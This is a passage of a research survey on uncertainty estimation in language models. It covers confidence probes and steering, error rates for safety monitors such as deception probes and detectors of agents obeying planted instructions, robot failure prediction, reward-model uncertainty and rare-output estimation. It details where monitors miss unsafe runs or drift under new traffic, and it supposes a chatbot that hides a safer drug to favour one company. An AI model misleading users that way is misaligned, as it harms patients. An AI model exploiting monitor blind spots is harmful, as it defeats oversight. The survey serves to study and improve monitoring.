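In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why a model's stated confidence is so unreliable if its activations contain better information. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

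The researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another linear probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked.

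The two probes used almost unrelated directions in activation space. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for each property, and these too were about as far apart as random ones.

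The relation also depended on the prompt and the method. When they instead took the difference between average activations for high and low values, the similarity between confidence and accuracy was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Asking for both at once may therefore make stated confidence worse.

Miao and Ungar changed a model's stated confidence by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. To compute the vector, they asked the model for its confidence under 11 instructions, some cautious and some bold, and subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence. Adding or subtracting this vector moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%.

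They then combined the probe with steering. For each question, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and a lookup table gave the steering strength that would, on average, make the model's stated confidence match that estimate. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

These experiments show that the model's internal states contain information about its uncertainty, but not that the model uses that information. The calibrated number comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model repeat it. A developer could display the probe's number without steering the model.

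They also do not show that the calibration carries over to new tasks. A steering vector built from mathematics problems did change stated confidence on other questions, strongly in Llama and by only about ten percentage points in Qwen. That is evidence of control over the number the model states, but Miao and Ungar report better calibration only for mathematics, the subject on which they built the method.

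### Whether models use their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving models the option of declining to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for declining, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

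This is good evidence that something related to confidence affects the decision, because the researchers measured confidence before the model could decline. But GPT-4o used the information badly, since accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves, a separation of 0.90 implies that answering the same number of questions, but picking those with the highest probabilities, would have given an accuracy of roughly 94%. The instructions may have contributed to the poor result, since they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

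To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They built the steering vector from 25 questions the model had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence, all correctly. The model declined to answer 66.5% of new questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret. The researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, so the vector probably includes a plain tendency to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the answers. But the model always picks the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as declining less often.

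The researchers also told models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models responded to the threshold, but Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and chose the one that worked best. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the earlier test. So models can use their confidence to decide when to answer, but a developer cannot assume that a given model will do so under a given prompt.

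Other work traces how models produce the confidence they state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models compute a confidence signal while answering and store it at the first position after the answer. They retrieve this signal when asked for their confidence, and it contains information beyond the token probabilities. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. These findings could both be true if the stored signal is informative and other components then raise the stated confidence.

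### The path through the layers

A probe usually reads activations at one layer. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) looked at how activations change from layer to layer. Each layer of a language model contains a small network that adds a vector to the model's running state. Adding up these vectors traces a path, and the researchers hypothesized that right and wrong answers take differently shaped paths.

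They described the path with eleven geometric features, such as the size of each update, the angle between successive updates and how direct the path is. To measure directness, they divided the distance from start to finish by the length of the path, which gives 1 for a straight path. Two updates of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles make a path of length 7 that ends at a distance of 5 from its start, so the ratio is 0.71.

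They calculated these features at every layer and gave them to a linear probe, together with the probability of the model's top answer. An 80-layer model produces about 1,600 inputs, many of them closely related. Two of the eleven features are numerically identical. The probe's training favours ignoring most of the inputs, which makes it easier to see which ones matter.

The study covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five datasets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions each. To score a method, the researchers ranked a model's answers by confidence, found the error rate for the most confident answer, the two most confident and so on, and averaged these rates. The probe beat the probability of the top answer on 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs. The probe helped most where that probability worked worst. For Llama-3.1-8B on a test of document summaries, the average error rate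 fell from 42.2% to 21.1%. For Qwen2.5-14B on a general-knowledge test, it fell only from 11.1% to 10.9%.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the baseline used none. A probe trained on the raw activations is a fairer comparison. The geometric features matched or beat the raw-activation probe on 24 pairs, but that probe did much better on some others, including the Llama summaries, where its average error rate was 13.0%. The main advantage of the geometric features is that people can interpret them. For instance, Qwen2.5-14B's errors on the summaries tended to involve unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network, while its errors on a reading-comprehension test involved a sideways drift near the middle.

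That difference between tasks is also the method's main weakness. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a new probe for each model and dataset. When they left one dataset out of training, the probe beat the baseline in only some cases. Their main score measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether the probe is well calibrated. Because they only observed the paths, the results also don't show whether the model itself uses this information.

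### Sensitivity to steering

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how much interference it took to change a model's answer. They expected answers that rest on solid knowledge to withstand more interference.

Their method uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state is about to produce. Just before the model answers, the researchers use the lens to find the most likely word at each of the last ten layers and pick the one that appears most often. They then steer all ten layers towards or away from that word, raising the strength α in steps of 0.01 up to 0.50. The margin is the smallest strength that changes the meaning of the answer:

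α\* = min { |α| : the answer under steering α differs in meaning from the original }

The experiments covered three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Correct answers had larger margins on average in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average margin was 0.151 for correct answers and 0.047 for incorrect ones. The margin involves no training on labelled answers, so this difference is evidence that robustness and correctness are related. But the separation between correct and incorrect answers was only 0.56–0.75.

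The margin did worst on TruthfulQA, questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, where its separation was at most about 0.58. Qwen's wrong answers there had an average margin of 0.128, larger than the average for its correct answers on any of the other four sets (0.076–0.093). A firmly learned misconception is apparently hard to change, so the margin has the same weakness as methods based on agreement. A cutoff chosen on one set of questions could also be badly wrong on another.

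Adding the margin to agreement among samples improved the separation in all 15 combinations of model and question set. On medical exam questions, however, adding it to token probability or token entropy slightly reduced the separation in all three models, so for a medical chatbot these baselines, which take less compute, would have been better on their own.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on Wikipedia material about particular people and things. Llama's accuracy on questions about these subjects rose from 11% to 55%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. For subjects left out of the training, its margin fell slightly. These results suggest that learning a fact makes the answer more robust. Qwen's results support this less clearly, because its margin rose almost as much for the untrained subjects (by 0.016) as for the trained ones (by 0.018), although its accuracy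 on the untrained ones barely changed.

Steering can show that a direction affects the answer, but not that the model monitors how fragile its answer is or takes this into account when it states its confidence. The margin is not a probability, and calibrating it would require labelled data.

### Where the uncertainty signal appears

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare these methods by distinguishing four places to look for uncertainty: the updates that individual components make, the model's running state, the token probabilities and the meanings of the answers. Each can be calculated from the one before, so information can be lost at each step but not added. The updates add up to the state, the state determines the token probabilities, and these determine how often the model gives each answer.

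If two internal states produce the same distribution of answers but differ in how likely those answers are to be correct, no method that uses only the answers can tell the states apart. This is a more exact form of the clustering objection, but it does not show how often such cases occur. Liang and colleagues therefore trained probes on increasingly rich sets of features from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the separation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

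| Features available to the probe | Trivia | Less familiar facts | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers, including 20 samples | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + running state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + updates by individual components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The internal features added at most 0.043 in one model and at most 0.020 in the other two. Agreement among samples therefore already contains most of the information these probes could find. One figure falls when the probe gets more features, which shows that a simple probe cannot always use the extra information.

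On questions with open-ended answers, the internal state helped most with confident errors. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern about such errors, but not their broader dismissal of agreement between sampled answers. In practice, the choice between the methods may depend on the compute and labelled data available, since agreement requires many samples for every question, whereas a probe can work from a single run but needs labelled examples first. The experiment measures what information an outside probe can extract, but again does not show whether the model uses it.

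### From easy questions to hard ones

A probe for correctness needs examples of the model's mistakes in its training data. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that these are getting harder to find because models now answer most questions in many existing datasets correctly. A probe trained on such data can reach a low error by always predicting a high chance of success. If it predicted 95% on a difficult exam where the model got 40% right, its confidence would be 55 percentage points too high.

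Hager and colleagues trained the probe on a deliberately damaged version of the model, which made more mistakes, and then applied it to the original. To damage the model, they either switched off random parts of its attention layers or partly reversed its training on easy science questions. The probe's calibration improved notably on hard questions, with little loss on easy ones, and the original model's accuracy did not change.

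The researchers had to choose how much damage to apply without any hard questions to check it on. They picked the setting at which the probe's predictions varied most, since a probe that gives every answer the same confidence isn't useful. The method depends on ignorance caused by the damage resembling real ignorance inside the model. Their results support this for multiple-choice science questions in three models of moderate size. Patients using a chatbot would also raise new subjects, use new wording and give incomplete information.

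### When to answer, abstain or ask

A developer who has a usable probability of correctness still has to decide how high it must be. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the threshold from two quantities. Let B be the benefit of giving a correct answer instead of withholding it, and H the benefit of withholding an incorrect answer instead of giving it. The system should answer only if

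probability of correctness > H / (B + H)

If withholding wrong drug advice is worth 19 times as much as giving right advice, the chatbot should answer only above 95%.

Subramani and colleagues scored confidence estimates from 0 to 1 by the quality of the decisions they lead to, averaged over all thresholds and six models. For tool-calling, in which a model operates other software, raw token probability scored 0.53, a statistical correction of it scored 0.78, and the best estimate based on activations scored 0.88. The activation-based estimate had a higher calibration error than the corrected probability (0.06 against 0.02), but it led to better decisions because it separated correct outputs from incorrect ones more sharply. For summaries of scientific papers, using activations scored 0.78, barely higher than the correction's 0.77.

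A correctness probe could give the same low score when the chatbot should ask the patient a follow-up question and when it should refer her to a pharmacist. To choose between them, the chatbot would need a separate test for missing information in her question.

Internal estimates of uncertainty could therefore reduce honest mistakes, especially in a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples. They offer much less protection against a model that acts against its users' interests. Suppose the chatbot has learned to favour one company's painkiller. It always recommends that drug, and everything it tells the patient is true, but it leaves out a safer alternative. Its sampled answers would agree with each other, and a good correctness probe would rightly score them as accurate. The developer would need a different tool, such as a probe for deception, to detect the bias.

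## Error rates for safety detectors, reward models and rare failures

Before a developer can cite a deception probe in a safety case, someone has to choose the score at which the probe flags deception and estimate how often it will be wrong. Interpretability research provides the probe and uncertainty quantification provides the error rate, and the judgment about safety depends on both.

### From a score to an alarm

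Researchers usually judge such a probe by how well it separates harmful from benign cases. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that this measure is a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. The measure averages over every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one, which has to be high enough to keep false alarms at a level reviewers can handle.

Gao sets the threshold with a method closely related to conformal prediction. The operator takes m benign cases that played no part in training, sorts their scores from highest to lowest and uses the r-th highest as the threshold. A new case triggers an alarm only if it scores above that. If the new case is benign and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of m + 1 cases. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top r places, so:

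expected false-alarm rate ≤ r / (m + 1)

With 999 benign cases and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, the expected rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A set with unusually few high-scoring cases gives a threshold that is too low. To allow for this, Gao bounds the rate using a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose 95th percentile here is about 1.6%. The true rate can exceed 1.6% only if fewer than ten of the 999 cases fell in the top 1.6% of benign scores, which has a 5% chance of happening. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would have to use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead, and would catch fewer harmful cases.

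Small calibration sets cannot support strict limits on the false-alarm rate. Even if the operator uses the highest benign score in the set as the threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever all m calibration cases fall outside the top 5% of benign scores. The probability of that is 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 5% only at 59 cases. A 1% limit requires 299 cases. With fewer cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold.

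The operator also has to decide whether one case is a reply or a whole conversation. If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each benign reply, a conversation of ten such replies has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when the errors are independent, but only a 5% chance when they always occur together. The rate per reply therefore doesn't determine the rate per conversation, so Gao calibrates on the highest score in each benign conversation.

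Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the confidence estimates of an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can be well calibrated at each step but badly calibrated for the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% when the steps are independent and 95% when they succeed or fail together. In their tests on agents working for up to 50 steps, averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

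Gao tested monitors on four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, and predicting whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in data it was reading, and whether a browser agent would fail. The table gives the results for probes at two limits on the false-alarm rate.

| Task | Benign cases for calibration | Separation | 5% limit: false alarms, caught | 10% limit: false alarms, caught |
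|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.94 | 1%, 50% | 2%, 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.93 | 2%, 72% | 9%, 78% |
| Planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 19%, 53% |
| Browser failure | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of its target cases at both limits, and no monitor did. Separation and catch rate differed most for planted instructions, where Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe run. One version of the probe had a separation of 0.92 across individual runs, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe run.

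A probe can become more useful even as its separation score falls. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its separation fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% limit.

### What activations can add

Gao also states a limit on what activations can reveal. Let O be everything the operator can observe, such as the full text given to the model, and let A be the activations. Because the model's weights are fixed, the same text always produces the same activations, so A is a function of O. For any fact Y, such as whether the model is about to do something harmful, it follows that:

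I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that someone who already has the text can learn nothing more about Y from the activations. Any rule based on activations is also a rule based on text, since the activations can be computed from the text. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

Probes can still be useful, because the best possible text monitor may need unlimited computation and training data. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, but finding them can take an enormous calculation. By the time a probe reads a model's activations, the model has already done much of the work of processing the text. The result also assumes that the text monitor has access to everything the model reads. If the model has read a document that the monitor cannot access, the activations may well contain information that the monitor lacks.

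The proposition limits what a successful probe can prove. A probe that beats a text classifier shows that the activations made some information easier to use, but not that they contain a hidden intention that no analysis of the text could have predicted.

In Gao's tests, adding a probe to a text monitor raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. For planted instructions, the combination caught one task and the text monitor alone caught two. The large gain on high-stakes requests is weak evidence for probes in general because the text monitor in that test relied only on the words used. In the other two tests, the text monitor also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. Reading the activations added almost nothing to the running time, so a probe may be worth using even where a slower text monitor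 could match it.

### What an alarm means when harm is rare

Suppose the medical chatbot holds a million conversations, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 benign conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. If the actual false-alarm rate is at the 1.6% bound, there are about 16,000 false alarms.

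The general formula is Bayes' rule. For a share π of harmful cases, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

probability that an alarm is genuine = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, f largely determines the result. The monitor in the example is still informative, since a conversation it flags is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. It would work as a first filter, leaving 10,009 conversations for a slower, more accurate check. But if the developer used it to block conversations automatically, nearly everyone blocked would be an innocent patient.

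For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. By the same calculation that gave 59 cases for a 5% limit, certifying that rate would take about 333,000 benign conversations. A sample of ordinary traffic that large would include about three harmful conversations. If reviewers failed to remove them and the probe gave them the highest scores, the threshold would be set above those scores, and the monitor would miss similar cases.

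The detection rate is usually less certain than the false-alarm rate because harmful examples are scarce. If a monitor catches nine of ten known harmful cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Benign calibration cases provide no information about this rate.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The 1% guarantee depends on a new benign case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the developer launches the chatbot in another language and harmless conversations in that language tend to score higher, more than 1% of them will score above the threshold. The 999 old conversations can't be used to measure this shift, and adding more like them would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise.

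This seems to have happened in Gao's test with planted instructions. At the 10% limit, the calibration cases gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the probe's false alarm rate, but the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new tasks (18.7%). If the new tasks had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

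Even without any shift, the guarantee covers only the average. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of tasks overall but on 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging program. The Slack rate is based on just two false alarms, so it is only a rough illustration. An operator who wants a limit for each group of users needs enough benign cases from each group.

### Failure prediction in robots

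Robots make it easier to test both error rates because they fail often and the failures are visible. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probe computes a failure score from the model's internal state at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold.

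An alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the bowl, so the researchers trained the probe only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure and counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. Their data included 3,180 attempts in simulation and on a real robot. A language model estimated the failure times from video, so these times are uncertain.

Podolinsky and colleagues looked for a threshold that met both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection with 90% confidence. If no threshold met both, the method abstained. They tried seven false-alarm limits between 10% and 50% in 14 simulated runs, each with a different split of the data. For limits of 15% and above, the method abstained in four to seven of the 14 runs, depending on the limit.

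When the method set a threshold, it met both the false-alarm and detection targets in every run on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of the runs where it set a threshold and the detection target in 57–90%. A conformal method that always sets a threshold met the false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones.

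This comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because its percentages leave out the runs in which it abstained, which were probably the hardest. The conformal method also guarantees only that the false-alarm rate will be low enough on average, so individual runs should often miss the target even on familiar tasks. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is harder to dismiss, and neither method has a guarantee there. With 14 runs, the researchers regard the percentages as trends.

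The probe also became less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers scored it by averaging its early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector whose early-detection rate equalled its false-alarm rate would score 20%. In simulation, the probe scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a new skill. On the real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones.

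With bounds on both error rates, Bayes' rule gives a minimum probability that an alarm is genuine. In these experiments the minimum was 58–71%, but it depends on how often the robot fails. For example, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a detection rate of 80%, 80% of alarms are genuine if the robot fails half the time, but only about 4% are genuine if it fails in 1% of attempts.

When the method abstains, the operator learns before deployment that the probe or the data cannot support the target error rate. For example, a factory manager who asks for at most 15% false alarms and gets no threshold can collect more data, accept a weaker target or keep a person watching the robot.

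### Uncertainty in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. Developers train it on pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of reply, the chatbot can learn to produce it. Estimates of the reward model's uncertainty could help developers discount doubtful scores or choose which replies to send to human judges.

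*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to produce such estimates. Each gives a reply a score r and an uncertainty u, from which the researchers build an interval around r. The standard model of preferences turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. With a margin of error of 0.3 on each score, the probability could be from 60% to 83%, and the model counts as confident because the two score intervals do not overlap. With a margin of 0.6, the range is 45% to 90%, so either response could be the preferred one.

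Two of the methods are ensembles. One combines small networks that share a frozen language model, and the other combines lightweight adjustments to the language model itself. The third method is Monte Carlo dropout, and the fourth puts a Bayesian linear model on top of a frozen language model. The researchers trained them on three datasets of human preferences, each with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and ranked them with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors.

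The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The language model's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with a frozen language model improved greatly when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. Most earlier studies had started from a general-purpose model instead. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

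In the two model sizes that the researchers examined closely, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. The low error for the bounds does not show that they are narrow, because bounds add to the error only when the true rate falls outside them, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have no error.

*RewardUQ* does not test whether better uncertainty estimates make the trained chatbot safer. The estimates concern only what the judges would prefer, so they would not reveal a bias the judges share, such as preferring reassuring answers to correct ones.

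### Failures too rare to sample

A developer who tests n random conversations and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion conversations. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether other methods could estimate such small probabilities with far fewer model runs.

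They defined the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the input is drawn at random from a given distribution. In their experiments, the property was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code.

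To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few to expect random sampling to produce a selected token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, draw such inputs more often, and weight each hit to correct for this. A hit on an input drawn 1,000 times as often as normal counts as 1/1,000 of a hit.

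Two other methods extrapolate from the model's internal states or output scores, so they do not need any sampled input to produce the target token. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the final activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how many of the n² artificial activations (4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs) would produce the token. The other method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

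The table gives the average loss, for which lower is better. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The first row shows the result of using the best single guess for all tokens, which is about the lowest loss random sampling could achieve.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
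| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and QLD's advantage over a constant guess shrank as the models grew. Even with many more samples, QLD did not match importance sampling, because it wrongly treats the two parts of an activation as independent.

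Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that rely on internal states, since importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

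Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a flaw in how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using known probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that needs no such adjustment and a new method that searches possible activations in stages. Each stage is fairly likely given the previous one, and multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the small probability. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion.

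The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD won because it tends to overestimate. A safety team would often prefer that bias, since underestimating a dangerous failure is usually the worse mistake. The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

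AISI's research agenda asks for new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and AISI has funded further work by Hilton and others at the Alignment Research Center. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses no sampling. It starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates from the weights how the mean, the spread and finer features of the distribution change from layer to layer. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. This is striking for a method based only on a network's internal workings, but the result applies to simple networks with random weights, and trained networks have structure that the calculation ignores.

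Other researchers estimate how often a model that samples its tokens at random produces a rare output in response to one fixed prompt. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied more than 300 events in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one type of event with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

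The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million in the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a year and the estimated failure rate is one in 100 million, an error of that size could put the true rate as high as one or two failures a year or as low as one every 160 years.

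Estimates guided by internal states can also depend heavily on the layer used. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the reference probability of one event was 22 in a million, while estimates based on the first three layers ranged from 1.3 to 44 in a million. For an event about eight times as common, all errors were below 25%.

A real safety failure would be harder to define than a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second model to judge whether an output is a failure. But if that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and real failures occurred once in a million answers, most of the flagged answers would be harmless. For inputs, Wu and Hilton chose random strings because they could write down the exact probability of each one, which nobody can do for patients' questions. They propose using another language model to generate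 the inputs, but the resulting estimate would apply to that model's questions, which may differ from the ones patients ask.

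## Studies of explanations combined with uncertainty for human users

People can make bad decisions even with a correct error estimate if they trust the system too much or too little. Matching trust to a system's actual reliability is called trust calibration, and some researchers try to help users do this by showing them both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate. Most experiments have found that these displays change how often people follow the system but do not improve their decisions.

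### The argument for showing both

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue for combining explanations with uncertainty estimates to help users who must quickly judge how far to trust an unfamiliar system. They had military coalitions in mind, where an analyst may have to use another country's software without time to learn its weaknesses. The analyst would use explanations to see what the system has learned and estimates of epistemic uncertainty to see what it hasn't.

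In their scenario, an image classifier identifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, so she suspects a mistake. She might not have suspected one from an uncertainty estimate alone, because the picture resembles the training data. Later the classifier labels a vehicle that has a new pattern, and the epistemic uncertainty is high, so she knows not to rely on the label. An explanation alone could mislead her in this case, because the image is unlike any in the training data.

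Tomsett and colleagues did not test any of this. They call the scenario "somewhat contrived" and say that research is still needed on how giving people uncertainty estimates along with explanations affects them. They also warn that people reason badly about probabilities, although expressing them as frequencies, such as "8 times out of 10", may help.

### Confidence and explanations tested separately

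In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested the effects of a model's confidence and of explanations separately. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. The workers made a prediction, saw information from a model and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, on which the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

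Half the workers saw the model's confidence scores. They switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas the others switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore calibrated workers' trust but did not make the final decisions more accurate.

Nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. Nobody saw both the chart and the confidence score. The researchers had hoped that the chart would show people when the model was unsure, but people relied on the model equally whatever its confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. With only nine people in each group of this comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

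Zhang and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores did not improve accuracy because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Suppose a bank's model has low confidence in its decisions on 100 loan applications and gets 60 of them right, while a loan officer would get 55 right. If she always uses her own judgment on these applications, the bank makes five fewer correct decisions. She can improve on the model only if she has useful knowledge that it lacks, as the analyst did about camouflage. The researchers tried to give half the workers such an advantage by hiding marital status from the model, but this did not make a significant difference.

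### Counterfactual explanations built from uncertainty

The bar chart did not show how certain the model was. Sokol and colleagues instead build uncertainty into the explanation itself. They work with counterfactual explanations. If x is a refused loan application, the usual method looks for the application x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), provided that the model approves x′

The resulting advice can be useless. Suppose the applicant earns £28,000 and owes £12,000. The table shows three changes that would lead to approval, using invented probabilities from an ensemble of two models and the entropy formula from the start of the report.

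| Change | Probability of approval from each model | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £30,000 | 0.52, 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hold £200,000 in savings | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Earn £31,000 and owe £8,000 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The first change is the smallest, but it only just crosses the boundary, where similar applicants are as likely to be refused as approved. The models disagree on the second because few people on that income have so much in savings. The third requires more from the applicant than the first, but both models are fairly confident of approval.

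Sokol and colleagues restate most of the properties that researchers want from a counterfactual in terms of uncertainty:

- **Validity** (the decision changes): a high probability of the desired decision.
- **Plausibility** (such a case could exist): low epistemic uncertainty.
- **Connectedness** (similar cases support it): low average epistemic uncertainty in the surrounding area.
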